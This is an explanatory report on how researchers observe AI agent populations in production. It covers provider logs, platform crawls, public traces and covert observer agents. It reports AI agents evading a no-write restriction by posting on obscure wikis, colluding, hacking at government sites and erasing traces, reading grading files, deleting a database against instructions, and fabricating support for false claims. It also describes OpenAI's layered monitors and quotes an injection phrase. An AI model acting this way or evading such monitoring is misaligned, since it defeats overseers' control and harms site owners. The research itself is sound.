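# Observing AI agents in production: covert observer agents, coverage and the limits of what can be inferred

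## What is a population of AI agents, and why observe it in production?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools and a memory, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. By 2026 people and companies had put large numbers of agents to work on email, code, customer service and public forums, where one agent's output often becomes another's input. An agent population is a large set of agents that share a platform, infrastructure or a task, whether or not they exchange messages. Researchers study these populations through public posts, logs from the companies that supply the models and, in a few cases, covert observer agents placed among the others without disclosing the research purpose. So far most of the evidence comes from public records and experiments, and very little from covert observers.

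### An agent and its working day

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, breaks the loop into three steps. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts with its tools, and observes the outcome, then plans again. Ordinary software surrounds the model. One layer, the harness, turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text. Another, the scaffold, supplies the tools, files and memory. A chatbot that answers a prompt and stops has no such loop, and Reid and colleagues do not count it as an agent.

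The operator is the person or organisation that configures and runs the agent. *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 laboratory study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, calls the operator the "owner" and distinguishes it from the provider, the company behind the underlying model. The provider shapes what an agent does through training, while the operator does so through instruction files and permissions.

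OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source personal assistant by the programmer Peter Steinberger. It runs on a machine the operator chooses and connects a language model to messaging apps, files and other services. Suppose an operator has given it access to a mailbox and a calendar. A scheduled job sends the operator a briefing at seven in the morning. Through the rest of the day, a timer called the heartbeat starts the agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of account, according to OpenClaw's documentation. At each heartbeat, the software prompts the model to read a checklist and follow it. The documentation's sample checklist has the agent look for urgent unread mail every half hour and for meetings that need preparation every two hours. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed acknowledgement, which the software discards without showing the operator.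 Otherwise, the agent may answer an email, run a script or message the operator. It keeps notes in a daily log and can rewrite its own instruction files.

In practice, agents work less smoothly. When Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it answered the same messages repeatedly until the researchers restricted it to unread ones. Their agents also seldom used the timer to pursue a goal on their own, and mostly went back to their owners for detailed instructions. How autonomous an agent is in this sense depends on the model and the set-up.

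The assistant with the mailbox runs in production, which means it works for a real person and a real purpose, outside any experiment. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents real email accounts and left them running around the clock, but they built the setting themselves, on isolated machines with a private chat server, so this was a realistic experiment, not production.

Agents form a multi-agent system once one of them can affect another's actions or the information it has. This can happen through messages or shared files, so two assistants that edit the same calendar qualify. Reid and colleagues concluded from consultations with industry that organisations in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to one another by design, and that different employees' agents interacted through shared documents, calendars and codebases. The main exception was coding, where one agent commonly starts several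 others to work on parts of a task.

In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "society" for populations with four properties: members that pursue their own objectives, shared rules, enough autonomy that the agents and not their programmers make the decisions, and sustained interaction at large scale. They argue that no valid society of agents exists yet by that standard. A thousand agents on the open internet would not qualify because they have no common rules. The standard is useful for theory, but an observer can count and describe a population without deciding whether it is a society, and agents that share no rules may be the ones most worth watching.

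### Moltbook and the heartbeat

The population that researchers have studied most is on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 27 January 2026. It works like Reddit. An agent writes a post in a topic community, called a submolt, and other agents comment on it and vote it up or down. The feed can rank posts by votes, and approval from other agents adds to an agent's "karma". People may read the posts. In March 2026 Meta announced that it was buying Moltbook and that the site's founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, would join Meta's Superintelligence Labs (Sobhan, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*, 2026).

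A person has to send an agent to Moltbook. The programmer Simon Willison described the steps in the forum's first week, in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026). The operator gives the agent a link to a page of instructions on Moltbook's site. The agent downloads a small set of files, registers an account and sends the operator a claim link. The operator then posts a tweet to verify ownership. One of the instructions adds an entry to the agent's heartbeat checklist. If at least four hours have passed since its last visit, the agent should fetch a fresh page of instructions from Moltbook, follow it and note the time. On each visit, the agent can read the feed, post, comment, vote or open a new submolt.

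Willison worried about security, since whoever controls the site can send new instructions to every agent that follows the file. The arrangement also matters for research, because Moltbook's owners could change what thousands of agents do within hours by editing a single page, and in the public record that would look like a shift in the agents' own habits. Agents that post on the heartbeat timer do so at fairly regular intervals. Human prompting disrupts this pattern, and Li (2026) used such disruptions to look for human involvement.

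Agents on the forum also serve as personal assistants and coding tools, as Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*. One early post described a program that an agent had built to turn a family physician's daily medical newsletter into a podcast for the commute. By default, the heartbeat runs in the same session as the operator's conversations, so text from strangers' agents can end up in the model's context next to the operator's private information.

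### Why tests of single agents are not enough

Developers mostly test models and agents one at a time. The case for watching whole populations rests on evidence that such tests miss things. *Red-teaming a network of agents* (Microsoft Research, April 2026) provides the most realistic evidence. It describes an exercise on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each working on behalf of a human. The agents ran on several OpenAI models and had different instructions and memories. A timer started each agent every few minutes. The agents posted in a forum, sent direct messages, arranged meetings and traded goods in a marketplace. The platform had some guardrails. Agents with poor reputation scores lost access to certain tools, and each agent had to wait 30 minutes between posts. The agents had already been talking to each other for weeks when the exercise took place.

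The researchers then red-teamed the network, meaning they acted as attackers. Their main result was that the reliability of individual agents did not predict how the network behaved. Harmful messages spread from agent to agent, false claims gained support as they spread, and the agents' habit of checking claims with one another sometimes made a falsehood more credible. In one case, a false accusation against an agent drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents made up corroborating details. The agent that had posted the accusation wrote 108 of those comments. When information passed through several agents, no single agent's view showed where the information had started.

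These are case studies, and Microsoft Research did not report running the same agents alone on matched tasks. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, made that comparison in a simulation. They had copies of one small language model act as security monitors that must either escalate an alert to a human or dismiss it. Two of the alerts differed only in whether a minor record was missing or had arrived. When the model worked alone, its probability of dismissal differed by 0.043 between the two. Magistrali and Shani then put twelve copies into a group, paired them at random over 15 rounds, and let each copy remember its last five encounters. In the group, the difference was 0.28 in the opposite direction. Each choice entered a partner's memory and influenced the partner's later choices, so a slight preference could reinforce itself even though no copy was dishonest.

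However, the experiment built in pressure to conform, because the prompt told the agents that matching their partner would earn a reward. The small gap seen when the model was tested alone also depended partly on which answer the prompt listed first. When the agents could read one another's reasons as well, the difference between the two alerts almost disappeared, and on clear-cut alerts the group settled close to the lone model's answer. Testing one agent therefore seems to predict a group's behavior fairly well in easy cases but poorly in borderline ones.

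Other experiments had similar results. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), a study of nine language models, groups of individually well-behaved agents could settle into stable bad states because each agent weighed its own leaning against the pull of the majority. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compares single agents with teams on practical tasks and concludes that "alignment does not compose by default". In one run, the agent that wrote the evaluation script for a news recommender devised a strategy that maximised misinformation, then asked the agent in charge of the ranking engine to approve it. The paper classes this failure as deference.

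Researchers do run bigger simulations, but a simulation contains only the variety that its designers put in. Magistrali and Shani used one model, one task and a memory of five encounters, whereas agents on a live platform come from many operators who write their own instructions, and they carry weeks or months of history. If group behaviour depends on such details, as the experiments suggest, researchers have to check the real population at some point.

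### Observing, intervening, simulating

In an observational study, researchers record what agents do without intervening. Such records can establish that a regularity exists in a real population, but they seldom settle why. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) observed Moltbook for more than eight months and collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments through the site's API. They found that a Moltbook post with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes (upvotes grow as the number of comments to the power 0.79), whereas on Reddit it has roughly ten times as many. The difference held month after month. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out four explanations, including a larger share of downvotes in big discussions and the author's standing, but they could not say what causes the pattern.

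An intervention changes something and records what follows. The Microsoft exercise was an intervention in a working platform, and *Agents of Chaos* was one in a live laboratory, where twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. Interventions are better than observation for identifying causes. If researchers send a message and the agents act on it, the message very probably helped cause the action. Interventions are worse for estimating how often failures happen, because provoking a failure doesn't show how often it happens unprovoked.

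In a simulation, researchers build the population themselves, so they can run it many times and change one condition at a time. This is why Lee and colleagues want testbeds in which autonomy, rules and scale are all adjustable. The drawback is that researchers have to argue that every result also holds for real agents.

An observer agent falls between the first two. It is observing as long as it only reads, but once it comments or votes it has intervened slightly, because votes help decide which posts other agents see.

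### Terms for judging a study

Coverage is the share of the agents, messages or events of interest that an observer could have recorded. De Marzo and colleagues' crawler collected essentially every new post in Moltbook's first weeks, but only about 85% from June 2026 onward.

Reactivity is a change in behaviour caused by being observed or by the observer's actions. The attacks by Microsoft Research started a discussion on the platform, which one agent turned into a privacy manifesto that became a top post. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. The later tests therefore measured a population whose behaviour had changed since the earlier ones.

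A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is supposed to measure. Moltbook posts are evidence about autonomous agents only if agents wrote them, and a security researcher told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify that they did.

Internal validity concerns whether the cause a study names produced the effect. Chen and colleagues found that the average number of comments per Moltbook post fell from 31.7 to 1.7 within three weeks of launch, but the site deleted a wave of spam in the same weeks that the novelty was wearing off, and there was no second forum for comparison.

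External validity is how far a result holds for other agents, places and times. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, one agent disabled its own email client to protect a stranger's secret. This shows that such behavior is possible, but the researchers did not set out to estimate failure rates, so we can't infer from it how often agents elsewhere do anything similar.

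## From where can researchers watch agents without joining them?

A vantage point is a place from which a researcher gets records of what agents do, such as a model company's logs, the machine an agent runs on, a platform's public interface, or an unrelated website that agents happened to use. Researchers can watch from any of these without taking part, but they see only the records that someone else's system keeps and its owner is willing to show. Surveys and incident registries are even less direct because they collect people's reports about agents.

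### Provider logs

Every request that an agent's software sends to the model includes the operator's instructions and the conversation so far. The model's provider can therefore see much of the information the agent had when it acted, unlike someone who can read only the agent's public posts.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used two sets of such records. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending an email. These came from the public API, the interface other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's Claude models. The second set came from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent.

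The API sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which calls came from the same agent on the same job, so the researchers had to judge each action using only the context that came with it. In Claude Code they could follow a session from start to finish and measure how long the agent worked before it stopped. The median was about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They could not do the same for an assistant that another company built on the API. If that assistant ran on a timer every half hour, the sample would contain at most a few disconnected calls from its day. The sample did include one group of routine system checks run at regular intervals, which scored 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk.

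Claude assigned those scores. It read each sampled call in context and estimated how risky the action was and whether a human was involved, and the researchers then grouped similar calls. The researchers could not read the underlying records because of privacy rules, so they checked the classifier against internal data where they could. By this method, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% looked irreversible. The 73% figure is best treated as an upper bound, because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none and rarely made the opposite mistake.

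The logs also don't show what happens inside the customer's own systems. Anthropic could not tell whether a financial trade that Claude ordered went through, and believed that many apparent data thefts were security tests. A human may also have reviewed an action afterwards without the provider seeing it. The privacy method drops any group of actions that too few customers perform. This is a sensible protection for customers, but a rare and strange behaviour confined to one operator's agents would not appear in the published results.

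The percentages also count tool calls rather than agents. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls, but its share of agents may well be smaller because coding agents make many calls per job. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, covering October 2025 to April 2026. Counts of sessions and people are easier to interpret, but they still come from a single product from one company.

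OpenAI has described using provider records differently, to catch misbehaviour among the agents it runs itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a staged system in which classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the word or piece of a word that the model produces at each step). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's tool actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing something concerning. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are otherwise expected to pause the activity. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) divides the automated part into four layers: activation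 probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

Even a provider does not examine everything on its own servers. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and the training runs it considered riskiest, rather than every run in which a model used tools. The expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes gaps in the system as it stood on 21 July, before these changes.

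This vantage point is useful to researchers because it shows the model's reasoning and internal activity, which outsiders have almost no other way to see. But outsiders depend on what the company decides to publish, and a monitor that searches for violations collects suspicious cases, which do not by themselves show what ordinary agents usually do.

### The machine an agent runs on

An operator can also watch an agent at the level of the operating system. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentSpy* that this is necessary because an agent's own log is incomplete. The log, which they call the trajectory, lists the model's reasoning, its actions and the results. If the agent runs a script that opens a private file and contacts an outside server, the trajectory will contain only the command that started the script. AgentSpy runs the agent in an isolated environment and records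 every program that starts, every file those programs open and every server they contact.

Bühler and colleagues tried this on 77 benchmark tasks, running each three times. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the benchmark's tests, the usual standard of success, the agent had done things unrelated to the task in 18% and had read the files used for grading in 7%. Monitoring did not measurably slow the agents down.

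These percentages come from benchmark runs, not from agents working for real users, so they don't carry over to production. The same incompleteness still occurs there, because it affects any agent that starts other programs. A system-level record, however, can show that an agent opened a file but not why. It also requires control of the machine, so it suits a company watching its own agents far better than an outsider studying thousands of other people's agents.

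### Crawling a platform

A public platform is the easiest place for outsiders to start. Moltbook has an API from which any program can request posts and profiles. Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, documented in detail how they copy it:

1. **Polling.** A program asks the API for the 50 newest posts every two minutes. It refreshes agents' profiles every 15 minutes and the descriptions of the forum's communities every hour. It also counts the words in recent posts every ten minutes. The program never posts, comments or votes.
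2. **Storage.** The program writes each item into a local SQLite database, together with the time when the agent created it and the time when the program fetched it. Once an hour it adds a snapshot of the whole platform, with the total numbers of agents, posts and comments and the number of agents active in the past day.
3. **Export.** From time to time a script copies new rows into Parquet files, a compressed format for large tables, with one file per table for each day. A small state file tells the script where the last export stopped. The script also goes back over the last seven days of posts, comments and profiles, because votes and comment counts keep changing.
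4. **Merging.** Where the same post turns up more than once, the script keeps the most recent copy and discards the others.

The last two steps limit what researchers can study with the archive. A post that had three votes after an hour and ninety after a week appears once, with the last score the collector recorded. Researchers can trace the platform's growth from the hourly snapshots, but they can't use the published files to follow how a single post's votes built up. The script also didn't log how many values had changed between copies.

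Gautam and colleagues describe a Moltbook dataset that anyone can download. It covers the 78 days from 27 January to 14 April 2026 and contains 2,615,098 posts by 175,886 agents, along with 1,213,007 comments. The dataset is a sample because Moltbook limits how many requests a program may make, and on the busiest days the collector missed most posts.

Gautam and colleagues withheld one table, the list of follows between agents, because they thought clusters in it might reveal which agents share an owner. The published table of agents still has a column for the owner's X handle, so the archive does not fully hide ownership.

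The archive also includes labels, which need more caution than the text. Gautam and colleagues flagged 9,247 posts as prompt injection, which is text written to take control of an agent that reads it. They matched posts against 11 patterns, such as the phrase "ignore previous instructions". This method would also flag a post that warns other agents about the phrase, and it would miss an attack worded in a way the patterns don't cover. The researchers have not measured how often either error happens. A similar set of patterns labels 64.1% of all posts as related to cryptocurrency.

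The archive doesn't include private messages, operators' instructions, agents' reasoning or the model behind each account, and more polling wouldn't recover them because the API doesn't return them. Votes appear only as totals. An agent that reads the feed every four hours and never writes doesn't appear in the posts or comments, although what it reads may well affect what it does elsewhere for its owner. Gautam and colleagues note that Meta, which now owns the forum, may change the terms on which outsiders get the data.

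### The German wiki

Agents also leave traces on websites not meant for them. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen then searched the open internet for other agents. On 4 September, they published collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a report and dataset of about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's.

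*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) quotes the team's account of how its search began. The team asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, what categories of website software an agent with restricted web access might still be able to write to. The answer included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis, and a script probed each category further. When the team asked for the best-known programs of this kind, UseModWiki, which is more than twenty years old, came second among the wikis.

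Most of the posts were on DSE wiki, a nearly abandoned German site for software developers that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. The team pieced together what had happened from the wiki's public edit history and access logs. The agents had a timed research task, usually five questions in a row, and were supposed to read the web without writing to it. They first managed to write to DSE wiki on 24 May 2026, and began by posting lists of useful links. A moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June. On 16 June the activity jumped, and the agents made around 13,000 edits over the next week. They now addressed one another directly, asked for answers and pooled results.

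On 21 June, internet addresses connected with OpenAI visited the wiki for the first time. The agents stopped abruptly the next day, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. Von Arx and her colleagues inferred that OpenAI had found the message board and intervened. The access logs are good evidence that someone connected with the company looked at the pages, but the inference that it intervened rests on the timing.

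The surviving record is nearly complete. The moderator had been deleting the agents' pages, but the team rebuilt most of them from the wikis' edit histories. A few could not be recovered, because the history saves only edits longer than 64 characters on DSE wiki and 100 on Fractal, another wiki the agents used. The loss is probably not random. A bare answer or a quick acknowledgement is more likely to fall under the threshold than a long list of links, so a count of how often agents replied to one another could be too low.

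The researchers then made their own cuts, redacting personal information and keeping only what they believed agents had written, plus the moderators' deletions. This protects the wiki's human users, but nobody can use the dataset alone to check how well the team told agents from people. That check requires the wiki itself, where nearly all the logs are still public. The dataset is more useful for questions about the posts themselves, such as whether agents copied from one another.

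The largest gap is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, which stayed inside OpenAI. On 20 June an agent posted a way around a restriction, and 14 minutes later another agent reported that it had worked. From the posts alone, a reader can't tell whether the second agent tried the method because of the first one's message, whether it regarded the method as forbidden, or whether its report was true. Von Arx and her colleagues describe the agents as colluding, meaning that they cooperated to gain an advantage on the task in a way the developers had not intended. The posts support this fairly well because it is mainly a claim about conduct, but they are much weaker evidence for any claim about what the agents understood or wanted.

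The missing reasoning would also help explain how so many separate agents ended up at the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have built knowledge of the site into the model, so that later agents could go there without searching. Alternatively, each agent may have found it by searching. The team could not establish whether the task was part of training or testing, which bears on Willison's idea. OpenAI could check, but an outsider could not do so even with the complete wiki.

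### Scan records and web archives

Three weeks after the wiki report, researchers at the nonprofit Transluce and several other organisations found traces of agents in a different public record, the scans published by urlquery. This security service visits a web address on request, checks the page for threats and publishes the result with the address and the time of the scan. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) identified about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that potentially came from agents. These included three attempts to hack public data providers, one of them an Australian government website.

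Cable and colleagues are confident about the activity from 6 March 2026 onwards, which began at least two months before any of the incidents already known, but they treat the traces from November 2025 as possible cases. They make this distinction because a scan record contains an address and a time but doesn't identify who or what requested the scan, and people and ordinary programs use the service too. They linked at least some of the scans to the agents that others had attributed to OpenAI, and put their data online for others to check.

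*OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields* (Rowan H-J, 2026) shows how one public trace can be linked to another. On 6 June, urlquery scanned a UN trade statistics site at 21:06 and 22:40. At 23:20, an account on Fractal created a page listing the exact URLs from those scans. The wikis' access logs contained 54 IP addresses behind that page and related activity, 45 of which had also been used to edit DSE wiki. Rowan H-J concluded that OpenAI's agents were very likely responsible for the scans, and added that OpenAI had confirmed its agents wrote the wiki posts. The IP addresses belong to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which many customers share, so they would be weak evidence alone, but they are fairly convincing when combined with the matching URLs and the timing.

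A week after their first report, Cable, Chiu and colleagues added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that saves pages on request (*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, 2026). They found two crude, unsuccessful hacking attempts against a US Department of Education site and Library and Archives Canada. They found no case in either dataset of agents reaching non-public information.

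The security firm Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours investigating the same affair, also using only public data, and its findings were less reassuring. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, reported that agents had reached staging environments, the test versions of websites that developers use before release. They also noted that some of the agents' tactics had erased records or made them inaccessible, so public information cannot rule out access to sensitive data. This is consistent with the narrower statement by Cable and colleagues about what they had found in two datasets, but it makes a clean result from public traces weak evidence that nothing happened, especially when the agents' methods affect which traces survive.

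Researchers often can't identify who is responsible for an agent. By mid-October, Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page listed further cases from volunteers, two of them marked "Model and operator unknown". Records of this kind are also selective, and more searching can't fix that. urlquery's entries are bound to overrepresent agents that ran into obstacles, because an agent that gets its data in the normal way has no reason to go through a scanning service. Nor can the thirty thousand scans be converted into a rate, because there is no count of the total agents or tasks.

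Researchers who find agents through public traces may also be tempted to do more than watch. In *We found a Chinese fleet*, Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) used urlquery records to find a large group of agents running on Tencent's cloud between 28 September and 8 October. The study stopped being passive when they then sent the agents messages and asked them questions.

### Asking the people who build agents

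Most agents inside companies leave no public traces, and only their operators and providers have the logs. Researchers can still ask the people who build the agents. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. The main results are based on the 86 respondents who described systems in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so some results are based on fewer responses.

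The systems in the survey were simple and closely supervised. About 68% took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. Only about 8% primarily served other software rather than human users. This is consistent with what Australian industry told Reid and colleagues, that organisations rarely connect agents to one another on purpose.

Interviews can reveal reasons that logs don't contain. Some teams, for example, kept older models running because a newer one would break the prompts and tests they had built around the old one. But interviews only provide developers' accounts of their agents, which can differ from how the agents behave. Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks, a Berkeley summit and online course, and social media, and they found interviewees partly through earlier contacts. Teams with a failed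 or embarrassing deployment may have been less willing to take part. Pan and colleagues ask readers not to treat the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is, and many of the figures, now a year old, are probably out of date.

People appear to supervise most agents in both the survey and Anthropic's logs, but the two percentages measure different things. The survey counts each system once, however many users it has, while a busy system may contribute thousands of tool calls to the API sample and a quiet one none. Anthropic's 73% therefore can't be used to confirm or contradict the survey's 68%.

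### Incident registries

Registries collect failures that someone has already made public. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, academic demonstrations, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to 2026. Each record needs a working source and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the check was not independent.

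The registry separates harm that occurred from harm that someone showed to be possible. In July 2025 a coding agent at the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, so the registry counts this as harm that occurred. A month earlier, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. No customer is known to have been harmed, so the registry classes it as a demonstration.

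Of all 487 records, 184 (38%) involve real harm. Kumar and colleagues explain that this share doesn't measure risk, because the registry samples public disclosures rather than deployments. Attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker account for 202 records, and 179 of these involved real harm, since people rarely report such events when nothing has happened. The other 285 records come from researchers who found or demonstrated a weakness, and only 5 of them involved harm. If security researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share of records involving harm would fall even if agents were no safer.

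The same problem affects comparisons inside the registry. Among records of generative systems in which the agent itself acted, 54% of those about fully autonomous agents involved real harm, against 8% for assistants. Autonomous agents may be more dangerous, but the two groups also reached the registry by different routes, and there is no count of how many agents of each kind ran without incident. Individual sources also affect the figures, as the overall share of real harm in this subset rises from 24% to 40% without the ten websites that supplied the most records.

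The registry is a good source of cases. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests in which an attacker triggers every failure. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker.

Companies also publish their own incident reports. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports can include details that no outsider could obtain, but the company chooses what to investigate and disclose. For example, OpenAI officials had known about the wiki episode for weeks before outside researchers made it public, according to a Reuters report that Willison quotes.

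### The vantage points compared

| Vantage point | What the records contain | Who has access | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's customer logs | Tool calls with their context; whole sessions for the provider's own products | The provider; others see published totals | Agents on other companies' models, effects outside the logs, links between API calls | Anthropic |
| Provider's internal monitoring | Actions, available reasoning and internal model activity | The provider and testers it invites | Runs outside the monitoring; most ordinary behaviour, in what the company publishes | OpenAI |
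| The agent's machine | Programs started, files opened, servers contacted | Whoever controls the machine | The reasons for an action; everyone else's agents | Bühler and colleagues |
| Platform crawl | Public posts, comments, profiles and vote totals | Anyone, while the platform allows it | Private messages, instructions, reasoning, silent readers | Gautam and colleagues |
| Agents' posts on other sites | Text, edit history and sometimes access logs | Anyone, if the site is public | Short deleted edits, reasoning, agents that wrote elsewhere | collusion.wiki |
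| Scan records and web archives | Requested addresses, times and some page content | Anyone, if the service publishes them | Often the model and operator; agents that never used the service | Cable and colleagues |
| Practitioner survey | Developers' descriptions of their systems and reasons | The researchers; others see published results | Behaviour the developers don't know about or don't report | Pan and colleagues |
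| Incident registry | Publicly disclosed failures and demonstrations | Anyone | Undisclosed incidents and the number of agents running without one | Kumar and colleagues |

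## What does a covert observer agent do, and who has used one?

A covert observer agent passes as an ordinary member of a population of agents and makes its own records from inside, so its researchers don't depend on what someone else's system keeps. The researchers hide its purpose from the other agents, their operators or the platform. None of the closest cases so far fully matches this description. In one, researchers sent agents in but measured the behaviour of those agents, not of the rest of the population. In others, people did the observing themselves. In the most informative case, Eicher and colleagues' group, Swarmchasers, investigated the agents on Tencent's cloud by setting up a service outside the population and questioning the agents that came to it.

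### Building an observer agent

A crawler collects a forum's public posts, so an observer agent is only worth building if researchers need something a crawler can't get. For example, they might want to know what strangers' agents ask of a new Moltbook member in private. The API doesn't return direct messages, but an outsider can see some of them by running an account that receives them.

The account needs an owner and a persona. On Moltbook, even an undisclosed observer needs an owner to claim it through an X account, and the owner's handle may end up in a public archive. A research group that uses its own X account reveals its connection to the agent to anyone who checks. If it opens a new X account instead, it is concealing the study on two platforms. The persona consists of a name, a profile and a character, which OpenClaw keeps in a file called SOUL.md. The persona probably affects which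 messages the agent receives, since one that claims to handle a company's payments is likely to attract different messages from one that writes poems.

The instructions specify what the agent should record and what it should leave alone. They should also cover what to do if another agent asks outright whether it is part of a study. The researchers have to settle beforehand the ethical question of whether the observer may lie, because otherwise the model will improvise an answer.

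An agent that keeps to Moltbook's four-hour interval visits at most 42 times a week. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, started each of their agents about 400 times in a week, or roughly once every 25 minutes. Visiting more often catches more of what moderators later delete, but it also makes the account look less like an ordinary member.

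The researchers also need a rule for posting. The observer could stay silent, reply only when another agent addresses it, or post a fixed set of messages written in advance. A silent newcomer will probably receive few private messages, so the observer in the example would need to post something, which would make the study a mild intervention. Fixed messages give every agent the same thing to respond to. If the observer writes freely, the researchers will find it harder to tell whether an odd reply reflects the other agent's habits or something the observer wrote.

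An observer needs enough memory to recognise an agent it has met before, but that memory also carries text written by strangers into later visits. In Wilson and colleagues' set-up, OpenClaw kept one session open across visits and summarised the older part when the session filled up. The researchers logged each time this happened, in case the agent's behaviour changed at that point. They also did not allow the agents to edit their own SOUL.md, since other people's agents had changed character after editing theirs.

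A model's summary is a poor research record because it contains only what the model selected. Ordinary software between the agent and the platform should therefore keep the main log, which saves and timestamps every response before the model reads it. A second log holds the agent's actions and notes. If an incident is missing from the notes, researchers can check whether it never reached the agent or the model overlooked it.

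Finally, the researchers have to keep the observer's credentials apart from their data. The agent reads text from strangers, some of whom are trying to take control of it, so its machine should hold nothing of value except the key to its own account. The logging software can send the records to separate storage, using a key that the agent can't read, so that a successful attack doesn't leak other people's messages or alter the data. Someone else could still take over the account. In February 2026 a breach at Moltbook reportedly exposed about 1.5 million API keys, and anyone with such a key could post as the agent it belonged to.

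### How far in, and who knows

Sociologists faced similar choices long before there were agents. In *Roles in Sociological Field Observations* (1958), Raymond Gold described four roles for a researcher in the field:

- A complete observer has no dealings with the people under study, who don't know that anyone is watching.
- An observer-as-participant makes brief and open contact, typically a single interview.
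- A participant-as-observer joins in for longer, and both sides know about the research.
- A complete participant passes as an ordinary member and keeps the research secret, for instance by taking a job in a factory to study how its workers form groups.

A program that crawls Moltbook is a complete observer, while a covert observer agent that posts and answers messages is a complete participant. A covert agent that only reads is harder to classify, because it has a member's account and hides its purpose but never interacts with anyone.

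Gold's scale is hard to apply to agent populations because it combines how much the researcher takes part with how much the others know. In a factory, "the others" are mostly the workers. In an agent population, they include at least the agents, their operators and the company that runs the platform, and researchers can inform any of these without informing the rest. Researchers can tell the agents through a line in the observer's profile, but this only reaches agents that read it, and they may lose the information when their session ends. The operators may never see what their agents read. The company can give permission without anyone else knowing.

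This last arrangement still leaves the study covert to the operators, whose private information an observer is quite likely to record. The term "covert" is therefore too vague unless a study also states what its researchers told the agents, the operators and the platform.

### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

The study by Wilson and colleagues at Columbia University has the technical setup closest to the design above. They ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on the live forum for a week in the spring of 2026. One agent kept the default settings as a control. Four differed from it in their personality file, four in the language model, and four in the file that sets operational rules and memory. All thirteen had the same heartbeat checklist.

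The personality file made the largest difference. Oracle, an agent instructed to speak rarely, averaged 9 words per post or comment, compared with 92 for the control and 261 for an agent called Explainer. Another agent, Contrarian, used phrases of disagreement about 33 times per hundred sentences, compared with 11 for the control. Changing the model had a smaller but clear effect, with average length ranging from 96 words for GPT 5.4 to 216 for Claude Opus 4.7.

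The results on where the agents posted are more useful to someone designing an observer than those that only confirm that agents follow their instructions. The control wrote in eight of Moltbook's communities, Oracle in five, and an agreeable agent called Mirror in four. The agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 wrote only in the general community. Wilson and colleagues counted where agents wrote, not where they read. But if an observer mostly reads where it writes, the choice of model could determine which parts of a forum appear in the data.

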